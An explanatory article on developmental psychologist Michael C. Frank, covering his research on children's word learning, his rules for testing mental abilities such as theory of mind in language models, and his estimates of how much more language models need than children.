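# Michael C. Frank on testing the mental abilities of language models and on why children learn from less data

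## Who is Michael Frank, and why does a child psychologist study language models?

Michael C. Frank is a developmental psychologist at Stanford University who studies how young children learn their first language. Since 2023 he has also written about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He asks what evidence would show that such a program has a mental ability, and why children learn to talk from so much less language than the programs need. He had studied children's word learning for well over a decade before he took up either question.

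Frank finished his doctorate at MIT in 2010 with a thesis called "Early word learning through communicative inference", and has taught at Stanford since. The title refers to how a child works out what a new word means, partly by inferring what the speaker is trying to say. In the Stanford Engineering interview *The future of language learning*, he gave the example of a baby on the floor whose parents are discussing a credit card bill. The baby can't see the bill and has never heard of one, and the parents talk too fast to follow. If a parent instead looks at a ball in front of the baby, points to it and says "kick the ball", the baby has a fair chance of learning something.

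### Checklists, transcripts and many laboratories

Much of what psychologists know about early vocabulary comes from parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI, is a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. Frank and his colleagues pool completed checklists in a public database called Wordbank, which at the time of the interview held reports on nearly 100,000 children in about 50 languages or dialects.

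Parents may exaggerate, but Frank told Stanford Engineering that the form covers particular things the child does now, and that few parents especially want to claim their child says "alligator". A single answer may be wrong, but the average over thousands of children is quite precise. Averaging reduces random mistakes more than it reduces a bias that most parents share, and Frank grants that some bias remains.

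The size of the database matters because children differ so much. Some 18-month-olds already say 50 to 75 words, while others say none and won't until they are two or older, according to a book on Wordbank by Frank and three co-authors, as reported in Stanford Magazine's *What the Kids Are Saying These Days*. A study of 15 children at one nursery school could easily miss most of that range.

The CDI measures what a child knows, while researchers studying what children hear often use CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the people around them. Frank's group built childes-db, a tool that lets researchers search the archive and repeat each other's analyses.

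He has also long been interested in whether published findings hold up. On his blog, Babies Learning Language, he has traced part of this interest to an early failure. When he was a new assistant professor, he and a graduate student repeatedly failed to replicate a well-known study by one of his former advisors, though they ended up thinking the effect was real. Failed replications are a particular risk in infant research because a laboratory can usually test only a few babies. In ManyBabies, a consortium Frank helped start, laboratories around the world agree on one procedure, run it separately and pool the results. Its first study, published in 2020, found that babies prefer child-directed speech, the high-pitched, exaggerated way adults talk to them.

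In 2025 MIT Press published *Experimentology*, a textbook on experimental methods that Frank wrote with seven colleagues and that anyone can read online. His research group, the Stanford Language and Cognition Lab, lists it on its publications page alongside a growing number of papers that compare children with language models. Frank still blogs about infancy research, teaching and books, but in 2023 he also posted a short piece titled "Why do LLMs learn so much slower than humans?"

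### From predicting text to modeling a mind

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text or a missing one. Its developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given "the dog chased the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A large language model, or LLM, is trained this way on hundreds of billions of words or more. It learns to produce grammatical sentences without anyone programming in the rules of grammar.

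Psychologists had used simple neural networks as models of children's learning for decades, Frank told Stanford Engineering, but those networks could not do very much. Language models caught his attention because they had learned English from enough exposure to it, and researchers could examine their inner workings in ways they could never examine a child's.

He and Noah Goodman, a Stanford colleague, turned this into a general argument in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (Frank and Goodman, 2025), published in the *Annual Review of Psychology*. They start from stimulus computability, their term for current models' ability to operate on much the same stimuli as people do. They propose training such models on a human-sized amount of data and probing them with careful experiments. A model that passes can then serve as a theory of some part of the mind and help explain and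 predict behavior.

Research on word learning shows why stimulus computability matters. According to one old proposal, children learn nouns by keeping track of which objects tend to be around when they hear a word. Earlier programs tested this on scenes that a researcher had reduced to lists, with the words "look", "a", "ball" paired with the labels BALL and SHOE. Critics objected that real rooms are cluttered and that the lists left out the hardest part of the problem. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on cluttered scenes by training networks on video and speech recorded by cameras that children wore on their heads. They did not present the networks as realistic models of a child. If a network learns nouns this way, that shows the strategy can work on the kind of input children get, but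 not whether children use it.

Limiting training data to a human-sized amount has a similar purpose. A network trained on far more text than any person will ever read might succeed by a method that a child couldn't use, in which case a psychologist would learn little about childhood from its success.

Other psychologists have different uses for AI. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, treat language models mainly as tools that could help a scattered field integrate its research and clarify its concepts. Other researchers train networks directly on records of what people do. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a network trained on 82.8 million moves by players of a four-in-a-row game. Researchers used its predictions to measure how predictable the players were and to find systematic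 failures in an existing theory of how people plan. That network learned from the behavior it was meant to predict. Frank and Goodman's proposal is more demanding because the model gets only the input a person gets, and the researcher then checks whether it produces human-like behavior.

### The case against treating AI systems as theories

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest think that much of this work rests on a confusion. Their article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in a June 2026 special issue of *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The Association for Psychological Science notes in *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* that most contributors to the issue reject the idea that AI is a rival to human intelligence. Van Rooij and Guest go much further. Radboud University quotes them in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with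 AI* as saying that research on AI models "will never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought".

They first claim that AI systems are not minds. They base this on their earlier mathematical argument that learning human-level cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as the range of situations widens. If this is right, existing systems can only be decoys, and a psychologist who tests them in place of human participants is studying the wrong thing.

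They also deny that AI systems are theories of the mind, for separate reasons. A system can predict something without explaining it, just as sailors had accurate tide tables long before anyone knew why there are tides. A close match also doesn't show that two things work alike, since a digital clock and a clock with hands show the same time using very different mechanisms.

The claim about minds barely affects Frank and Goodman's proposal, because a program can model word learning without understanding words, just as it can model a storm without producing rain. The proposal also relies on child participants rather than replacing them, since researchers need data from many children, like Wordbank's, to compare with the model. The intractability argument concerns the whole range of human thought, so it doesn't settle whether a network can learn a few hundred nouns from video. Van Rooij and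 Guest would answer that a model of one narrow task is not yet a theory of a human capacity, and that models which work on small problems tend not to scale, which is a fair warning about how much any one model can establish.

The claim about theories is different, because Frank and Goodman do want models to serve as theories. Frank has since accepted much of the criticism. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, which Frank co-wrote, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that a match between a model's behavior and people's is never enough by itself. They set out four steps and illustrate them with Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern.

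1. Translate the task into a form the model can take in, while keeping what made it informative. For Raven's matrices, researchers turned shapes and colors into digits and preserved the relations between them.
2. State which output of the model corresponds to which human measure. The answer the model picks might stand for a person's choice, or its uncertainty might stand for the time a person takes.
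3. Compare the model with people in detail, including which puzzles each gets wrong, since two equal averages can hide opposite patterns.
4. Compare several models that differ in their design or training, to find out which ingredient the human-like behavior depends on.

The last step does most to answer the tide-table objection. A researcher can remove the pictures from a network's training data, or reorder the text, and see whether the human-like pattern disappears, which is impossible with a tide table. The clock objection is harder to answer. Two systems might respond alike to every such change and still work differently inside, as Shah and colleagues concede. They recommend studying the network's internal workings too, but admit that its parts don't map neatly onto psychological notions such as working memory. So the method can show that a given kind of input is enough for a given kind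 of learner, and sometimes that the learner needs it, but it gives much weaker evidence about how a child's mind learns.

Frank's interest in these systems is scientific, and he does not appear to have published a position on AI risk, regulation or alignment in the AI-safety sense. The closest thing is a March 2026 episode of the podcast Many Minds in which, according to the host's note, he and the psychologist Gary Lupyan discuss "being concerned about the technology as people".

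### AI in Frank's own laboratory

Van Rooij and Guest also worry that automating research will leave scientists less skilled and their theories poorer. Frank uses AI heavily in his own research and shares some of this concern. On 29 October 2026 he published *My lab's AI policies and norms* on Babies Learning Language. It sets out rules for his group, starting from the principle that "science is not just for making more PDFs".

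Members of Frank's lab must write every word of their papers themselves. Frank thinks writing keeps people in charge of the research and able to understand it, and prevents some accidental errors and fabrications. Every paper must state what its authors used AI for, even if they didn't use it. An AI model must also review each paper before it is submitted. Frank runs these reviews after reading the manuscript himself, often several times, and says he is embarrassed by how much the models catch that he missed. Authors must consider the model's suggestions but can reject them, since some will be wrong.

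Other rules protect participants by barring lab members from giving commercial models any information that identifies them. Lab members may share recordings only with models that run locally or whose providers have agreed not to train on them. The lab also advises members to read a paper before discussing it with a model, because the effort of reading helps them remember it.

Twelve days later Frank published *An AI audit of my work's computational reproducibility* (2026), which describes how he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check every journal paper he had written or co-written in the previous five years. Of the 79 papers, 59 reported empirical data. The others were mostly reviews, commentaries and methods papers.

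The authors had posted at least some data and code for 58 of the 59. Claude could rerun 31 of those 58 in full. For 26 of the other 27, it could rebuild the analysis or start from an intermediate file. The code for the last one was too incomplete. Frank judged these results pretty good.

He was less happy with the accuracy of the numbers. In 40 of the 58 papers, at least one published number differed by more than 10% from what Claude could reproduce, a threshold Frank's group had earlier applied to other people's work. Only about 2% of all the numbers were off by that much, or about three in a typical paper of 155 numbers. Many of the discrepancies were apparently typing errors, and none changed a major claim.

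Frank was more troubled by numbers that could be reproduced but came from the wrong calculation. Claude flagged at least one error in more than half of the papers. In one, the authors had coded participants with missing information about social background as coming from well-off families, which shrank some estimated effects by about a quarter. In another, a mistake in coding the stimuli had hidden a positive result in one task of a large replication project.

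The most serious problem is a bug in the code for training a model. As far as Frank and the paper's first author can tell, the bug invalidates the model and produced a false result that looked like a finding. They are working out whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction.

These findings are provisional because Frank had examined some of Claude's reports in detail but had not checked most of them, and he disagreed with some of the errors it flagged. Until people check the reports by hand, nobody knows how many of the flagged errors are real or how many mistakes Claude missed. Frank plans to take each report to the paper's authors and to post a list of the errors that don't call for a formal correction. He has not named the paper with the training bug, so readers of his modeling work can't yet tell which result is in doubt.

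## What would show that a language model has a mental ability?

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski announced that GPT-3.5, a model made by OpenAI, had a theory of mind at the level of a nine-year-old. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Kosinski's evidence came from short stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A character reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to say what she thinks the bag contains. GPT-3.5 usually gave the right answer, chocolate, and also said correctly that the bag held popcorn.

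Other researchers were testing models on cause and effect, logic and much else. In a Twitter thread on 4 April, Frank (2023) called many, possibly most, of these evaluations "deeply flawed". He wanted ground rules for claims about whether models have any of these abilities, and took no side on whether they do.

### Frank's rules, applied to one story

Frank borrowed his rules from experimental psychology because chatbots gave different answers to the same question and nobody outside the company could control which version they were testing. He asked for many generated responses, many test items, a range of prompts, a control condition, and an argument that the task measures the ability in question. After people replied to the thread, he added that the test items should be absent from the model's training data and that researchers should vary the model's settings.

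A story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children in 1983 shows what each rule is for. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. Children start to answer "blue" reliably at around age four.

Each answer from a model, called a generation, is sampled partly at random. A model that answers "blue" once may answer "green" the next time, so the experimenter has to ask many times. But a hundred answers about Maxi only show how the model handles that story. Supporting a claim about false beliefs in general takes dozens of stories with other people, objects and places.

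The wording of a story can also affect the answers. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave such stories to 41 models and compared their answers with those of 613 people. Some stories ended "John thinks the book is in the..." and others "John looks for the book in the...". Both people and models named the old location more often after "thinks", perhaps because English speakers tend to say "John thinks" when John may be wrong. The old location is the right answer in a false-belief story, so an experimenter who used only "thinks" would get inflated scores.

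Researchers need an argument about the task because a construct is different from its operationalization. Theory of mind is a construct, an ability nobody can observe directly, and the Maxi story with its scoring is one operationalization of it. The researcher has to explain why answering "blue" requires keeping track of Maxi's belief, since a model could also get that answer by naming whichever cupboard the story mentions first. Trott and colleagues addressed this by varying which location came first and which came last.

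A control condition matches the main task in everything except the ability under test. For false beliefs, psychologists often use a false photograph. Someone photographs the chocolate in the blue cupboard, Maxi's mother then moves the chocolate, and the reader has to say where it is in the photograph. As in the false-belief task, the reader has to remember two places and ignore the current one, but doesn't have to think about anyone's mind. Each combination of results on the two tasks supports a different conclusion.

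| False-belief stories | False-photograph stories | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can keep an outdated record apart from the present facts. Nothing yet shows that it handles beliefs differently from photographs. |
| Right | Wrong | Something about belief stories helps. It may be a grasp of beliefs, or just more exposure to a famous kind of story. |
| Wrong | Right | The model copes with the memory load and the wording, so the trouble probably lies with beliefs. |
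| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing follows about beliefs, because the model may not have followed the stories at all. |

Even in the top row, a model could succeed by naming the old location every time. A true-belief story, in which Maxi stays and watches his mother move the chocolate, can reveal this. In results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right on one set of reworded stories, but only 36% of the true-belief ones.

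The last two rules guard against memorization and luck. The Maxi story appears in textbooks and many articles, so a model's training data may include the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, which can hide how close it came to giving the other one.

### The transparent popcorn bag

Kosinski's study used new stories, so they couldn't have been in GPT-3.5's training data, but the study lacked true-belief controls. The psychologist Tomer Ullman supplied some within weeks. In one version the bag is transparent, in another a friend tells the character what is inside, and in a third she filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still tended to answer "chocolate". Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, reports that Kosinski then added true-belief controls and GPT-3.5's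 score fell from 90% to 35%.

By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, which scored 90% even with the controls. Ivanova considered that result uninformative because people had been discussing the stories and Ullman's changes online for some time and OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's training data.

Newer models do much better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on seven kinds of alteration. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all trained to reason step by step before answering. The models were nearly perfect on the standard false-belief stories and solved most of the altered ones. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped. On the ten stories covering five of the seven alterations, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off.

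No model properly solved the other two alterations. One used the transparent container, and the other replaced "in" with "on", so that the object sat in plain view. In an example of the second, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, Lin moves it to the suitcase, and Adu comes home. Adu should be able to see the flower, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and its reasoning included the remark "This is a classic false belief task".

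That looks a lot like a model recognizing a famous test and giving the famous answer. De Haan and colleagues instead think the change seems trivial only to readers who can picture the room, and that a model working from words alone has to take several extra steps. Their experiment used two stories for each alteration, well short of the many items Frank calls for, so it can't show which explanation is right. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

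### What lies behind an answer

Later in 2023 Frank extended the argument in a short commentary for *Nature Reviews Psychology*, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*. He asked readers to imagine first contact with an alien intelligence. Scientists would want to know whether the aliens understood other minds or could reason about causes. Frank pointed out that developmental psychologists have long faced the same questions about young children, whom he called "another kind of alien intelligence".

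The commentary is mostly about which abstractions support a model's behavior, which is a separate question from whether the behavior is correct. For example, many young children can recite "one, two, three" before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities. Telling them apart from children who know what three is requires a task other than reciting.

The problem is worse with babies, because they can't explain themselves. Frank cites experiments in which eight-month-olds picked up statistical patterns and ten-month-olds inferred how much someone values a goal from how much effort that person put into reaching it. Researchers had to design situations in which a baby with the ability would behave differently from one without it. Frank presents such methods as a complement to the standard computational ones.

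Some of those computational methods examine the inside of the network. One uses a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues used probes in 2024 on two small models processing false-belief stories. The probes could separately read what the character believed and what was true in the story, so the models kept the two apart in some form. A probe alone doesn't show that a model uses the information when it answers. Work on causal abstraction, which Frank also cites, tests this by changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts.

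Frank argued in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023), a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that language models could help scientists study how language and reasoning emerge, provided that the models are openly accessible. Jennifer Hu, who has worked with Frank, goes further in an encyclopedia entry, *AI Model Evaluation* (2026). She writes that working out how a model's training data or design supports an ability is feasible only with open models.

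The study by Trott and colleagues shows the benefits and drawbacks of testing open models. An earlier version used a single OpenAI model, which the company later withdrew, so nobody can now repeat it. The 41 models in the new study are all free to download, and their developers have published facts such as their size. Only 14 of the 41 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model got 74.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

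But the models were fairly small. The researchers left out the best commercial systems on purpose, and they concede that those would probably score higher. So the most interpretable results come from models well behind the state of the art, and anyone who tests the best models has to do so without knowing what they were trained on. Adults missed about one answer in six, so a model that scores below 100% may be doing no worse than a person.

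### When a failure misleads

A test can give a model too little credit as well as too much, and psychologists who study children worry equally about both errors. A three-year-old may have an ability but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for anything that makes a test harder but is unrelated to the ability being tested.

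Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether the same thing happens to models, and whether it happens more to weaker ones. They tested four abilities, each in a harder and an easier way.

| Ability | Example | Harder way | Easier way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Complete a grid of digits that follows a pattern | The model writes the missing digits | Compare the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers |
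| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together. The chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | The model writes an answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next, then read off the probability of the right one | Read off that probability with no question |
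| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). None had received the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. For three of the abilities, they measured the gap between the two methods in log odds. The log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of right answers. A model that scores 80% the easier way and 50% the harder way has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. For word prediction, they subtracted one log probability from the other.

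On all four tests, the gap between the easier and harder methods tended to shrink as models grew. The researchers also gave the analogy and word-prediction tests to one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. The easier method revealed the ability earlier in training. So a researcher who used only the harder method could conclude that an ability appears suddenly in large models, even though smaller ones already had some of it.

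One exception to the pattern was the Pythia family, which had far less training data than the others. Its gap hardly changed with size on most of the tests. The coat problem also raises a doubt about what the easier format reveals. Larger models did no better on such problems, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred strange answers to both. That doesn't look like hidden reasoning. The small models may simply have missed what makes the tempting answer tempting, in which case the easier format overstated their ability.

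Ivanova describes a clearer case of a misleading failure. Researchers had found that models couldn't choose the right verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds is/are...", while people could. But the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback on their answers, and the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few example sentences before the question, the model Chinchilla did better than the people had.

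If task demands can excuse any failure, though, no result could count against a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the suspected demand and testing it separately. In Ullman's transparent bag task, for example, the models may have understood beliefs but not worked out that a person can see through the plastic. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. An experimenter could test this by adding a hint that the character can see the popcorn and checking whether the errors disappear.

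That would not necessarily show that the models have theory of mind. Knowing what someone can see is arguably part of understanding their mind. If so, the hint would supply some of the ability being tested. Researchers have to say what theory of mind includes before they can say which difficulties are irrelevant to it, which is why Frank's demand for an explicit argument about the task matters so much.

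### Can a test for people measure the same thing in a machine?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, borrowed Frank's alien comparison for a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. She proposes six principles in her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in machines.
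2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Separate what a system can do from what it manages to show on a particular test.
6. Study the errors, and welcome negative results.

The second and third overlap heavily with Frank's thread, and Mitchell illustrates the fifth with Hu and Frank's study. The fourth adds something that a list of controls can miss. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models puzzles about abstract ideas such as "horizontal" and "vertical". Each puzzle showed colored grids changing according to a rule, and the models received the colors as numbers. They had to produce the next grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70%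 for the models. On one puzzle, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that ignored orientation and didn't fit the examples but happened to give the correct grid, so scoring only the grids would have credited it with abstract reasoning.

Mitchell also gives an example from infant research, which shows that controls rule out only the explanations somebody has thought of. In 2007 researchers who had run several controls reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes, and found that babies' choices followed the bouncing. The first group disputed this with new experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories, organized through ManyBabies, found no preference for the helper.

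A test that works for people may still measure something else in a machine. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether the false-belief task captures theory of mind even in humans. But a model has probably been trained on thousands of pages about false-belief tests, so it may pass in a way that a four-year-old can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that models that correctly state what someone believes don't always act accordingly. We would expect a person who can do the first to do the second, and that expectation is a large part of why answers to a few false-belief stories seem informative.

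Frank's rules help with this problem but can't remove it, because most of them concern how to run a test well and only one concerns whether it is the right test. Better evidence would come from many tasks that differ in form, including some that require the model to use its knowledge of another person's beliefs. Ivanova argues that theory of mind would be a more plausible explanation if a model did well on 20 such tasks than if it did well on one.

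According to Hu, researchers also disagree about whether to test people and models with the same procedure or adapt the procedure to how each works. The verb experiment shows that identical questions can favor people when only they get practice. But if experimenters adapt the procedure, they can keep helping a model until it passes. Frank wants tests that children and models can both take on comparable terms, and in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) he suggests that unequal tests could explain much of the apparent difference in how efficiently the two learn.

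## How much more language do models need than children, and why?

Unequal tests can't explain the whole difference, because models take in far more language than children do. In *Bridging the data gap* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, November 2023), Frank estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children.

### From words a month to a ratio

A child surrounded by talk hears about 1 million words a month, while one in a home with very little talk hears closer to 100,000. So by age five, a child has heard roughly 6 million to 60 million words.

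By the age of 20, someone from the talkative home has heard a little over 200 million words. Reading two or three books of 100,000 words a week adds at least 10 million words a year, and after 10 to 15 years the total could reach 400 million. Frank put the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at 500 billion tokens. Dividing that by each of the human figures gives the data gap. The last column repeats the division for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 and trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

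| Person | Words so far | GPT-3's data (500 billion tokens) | Llama 3.1's data (15 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, quiet home | 6 million | 83,000 times as much | 2.5 million times |
| Five-year-old, talkative home | 60 million | 8,300 times | 250,000 times |
| Heavy reader aged 20 | 400 million | 1,250 times | 37,500 times |

By a common rule of thumb, a token is three quarters of a word, so converting tokens to words reduces 83,000 to about 62,000. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much language children hear, where the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ten. Researchers get those bounds by recording samples of family life and extrapolating, and the totals include speech not addressed to the child.

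The ratios also compare what models and children received, which may differ from what models need. Frank treats the comparison as informative because in-context learning, the ability that interested him most, seemed to appear only in very large models. In-context learning means taking on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. A five-year-old from the quiet home can already learn the rules of a new board game at school. The gap may be much smaller for a different milestone, such as preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

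Frank first posted the comparison on Twitter and then on his blog on 27 March 2023, where he also put the gap at four to five orders of magnitude. By June 2025 he had widened the range. The abstract of his talk *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) puts the gap at at least three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes as much as six. The upper figure reflects larger training sets, as the Llama column shows. His figures for children have barely changed. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses the same monthly range and gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound by age three.

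Other published figures differ mostly because they compare different models with different children. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022) puts the ratio at roughly a thousand. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Spreading GPT-3's 500 billion tokens over 92,000 years gives about 5.4 million a year, well within Frank's range for a child.

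### What evolution might have built in

Frank offers three explanations, which may all be true at once: what evolution built into the human mind, experience through the senses, and social interaction.

Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects, people and events before they learn anything, or brains wired to develop it quickly. Either way, children would have less to work out from what they hear.

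Many linguists have argued, more specifically, that something innate must steer children to the right grammar, because what they hear fits several possible grammars. This is called the poverty of the stimulus argument. For example, no parent explains that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is bad English, yet children reliably come to know it. Noam Chomsky called what children inherit Universal Grammar.

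Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thinks the record of neural networks supports that view. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, which *Psychological Review* published in November 2025, Bowers argues that researchers have trained networks under conditions too unlike childhood to show that children manage without innate knowledge of language. The article also draws three contrasts:

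- Children exposed only to a degraded language create a well-structured one. Networks don't.
- People have a critical period for learning language and networks don't, though adding a built-in bias to a network makes it more like people.
- Networks learn "impossible" languages about as easily as real ones, and people don't.

An impossible language breaks rules that all known human languages follow. Researchers can make one by, for example, reversing part of every English sentence. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that a child who expects only certain kinds of language has fewer possibilities to rule out, and so should learn quickly. A learner without those expectations should need far more data and should find many impossible languages no harder than real ones, which is how Bowers and Mitchell think language models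 behave.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald interpret the same experiments differently. They cite a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues in which models learned real English faster than impossible versions of it. Bowers and Mitchell reply that only two of the versions gave the models much trouble. One put the words in random order, which left no order to learn. The other scrambled the words in a different fixed way for each sentence length, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy as English.

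That is a fair answer about the models, but the argument also depends on how well children would learn half-reversed English, and nobody can raise a child on it to find out. The biases that models lack also don't have to be about grammar, since limits on human memory could make some languages easier for children to learn than others.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested whether a learner needs innate grammar. They trained networks with no built-in grammar on input similar to a child's in amount and kind, then tested them on five grammatical phenomena central to the debate over innate grammar. The networks could generalize after as few as 10 million words, so innate grammar may not be necessary for learning these patterns. But they still learned less efficiently than children.

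Other researchers have tried to give a network that advantage. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started with a statistical model that favors some generalizations over others. They transferred its biases to a network, which could then learn from limited natural text. Bowers disputes how much data this saves.

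In October 2026, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) made a more radical attempt in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They argue that the data gap between models and children reflects "how much prior knowledge each brings to the data". They trained a network on 150 billion tokens that contained no human language. A small random program generated each training sequence, and the network never saw the same program twice, so it couldn't memorize any one pattern and had to get better at working out new ones.

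They then froze the network and had it predict Wikipedia text in six languages, one byte at a time. A byte is the unit in which computers store text (one letter in English, up to three bytes for a character in Chinese or Hindi). At the start, the network's prediction error was 8 bits per byte, the score for guessing blindly among 256 possibilities. After a million bytes, the error had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is roughly 170,000 words, or less than two months of listening for a child in the quiet home.

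This gives some support to Frank's evolutionary explanation, because a network prepared in advance learned a lot from very little language. It also suggests that the preparation needn't include grammar, which counts somewhat against Bowers's view. But predicting the next byte is far from understanding a sentence. And Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs partly by testing the network on real language, so the preparation indirectly included some information about language.

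### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children see, touch, smell and taste the things people talk about, while a model trained on text has to infer what the world is like from words. Frank suggests that sensory experience helps children build theories of the world and gives many words something concrete to refer to.

Some people in machine learning go further and deny that children have less data at all. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 47 million waking seconds by age three. One of Meta's early Llama models was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or about 22 trillion bits if each token counts as 16 bits. That is about 470,000 bits for each of the child's waking seconds, so a child whose senses deliver more than that has taken in more data than the model. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives about 5 million bits a second. The light reaching a child's eyes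 carries far more than either figure, though the brain discards most of it.

This calculation wrongly treats all bits as equally useful. An hour of looking at the bedroom ceiling gives a child an enormous number of bits but no English. Defenders of the calculation correctly point out that internet text is repetitive too, but even repetitive text is language, and the question is why children need so little language. Children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be essential, although touch and hearing still connect their words to things.

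A more useful test is whether sensory input lets a learner manage with fewer words. The head-camera study by Frank and colleagues suggests that this depends on the learner's existing visual skills. Their networks learned nouns far better when they started with visual skills learned from about 1.7 billion internet images than when they learned those skills only from the children's own video. The researchers note that children may learn such skills from experience or partly inherit them. If children inherit them, the sensory explanation depends in part on the evolutionary one.

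### Talking with people

Children receive much of their language in exchanges they take part in, and adults simplify some of it. A model in training predicts text from unrelated sources and can't ask anyone what it means. In 2023 Frank cited ChatGPT as a sign that interaction matters. OpenAI had trained it further using human feedback, and he thought this probably explained why it responded so well in conversation. But the model had learned from a huge amount of text before it received that feedback, so ChatGPT shows that interaction can change how a model uses language but doesn't show that it reduces how much text a model needs.

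It is also unclear why social input should help a model. Infants may learn more from someone who engages with them because they take in more of what that person says, but a model's training procedure already uses every token it gets. If interaction helps children mainly by holding their attention, adding it to a model's training might achieve nothing.

Interaction could still help by supplying information that isn't in the words, such as where a parent is looking. Older children can also ask about exactly what they don't understand. The case for simplified speech looks weaker than it did in 2023. In his August 2026 paper, Frank notes that parents don't typically adjust their language closely to a child's level, and that giving models simpler text first hasn't improved them.

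Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues combine the senses and social life in a single 2025 framework. According to the institute, the framework holds that how children learn from information matters more than how much of it they get. Children create their own opportunities to learn, and these change as their physical and social skills grow. A baby who can crawl reaches new toys, and one who can point gets adults to talk about whatever interests it. Rowland and her colleagues assembled the framework from existing research in several fields. It identifies activities that may help explain why children need less language than models, but it doesn't measure how many words of input any of them saves.

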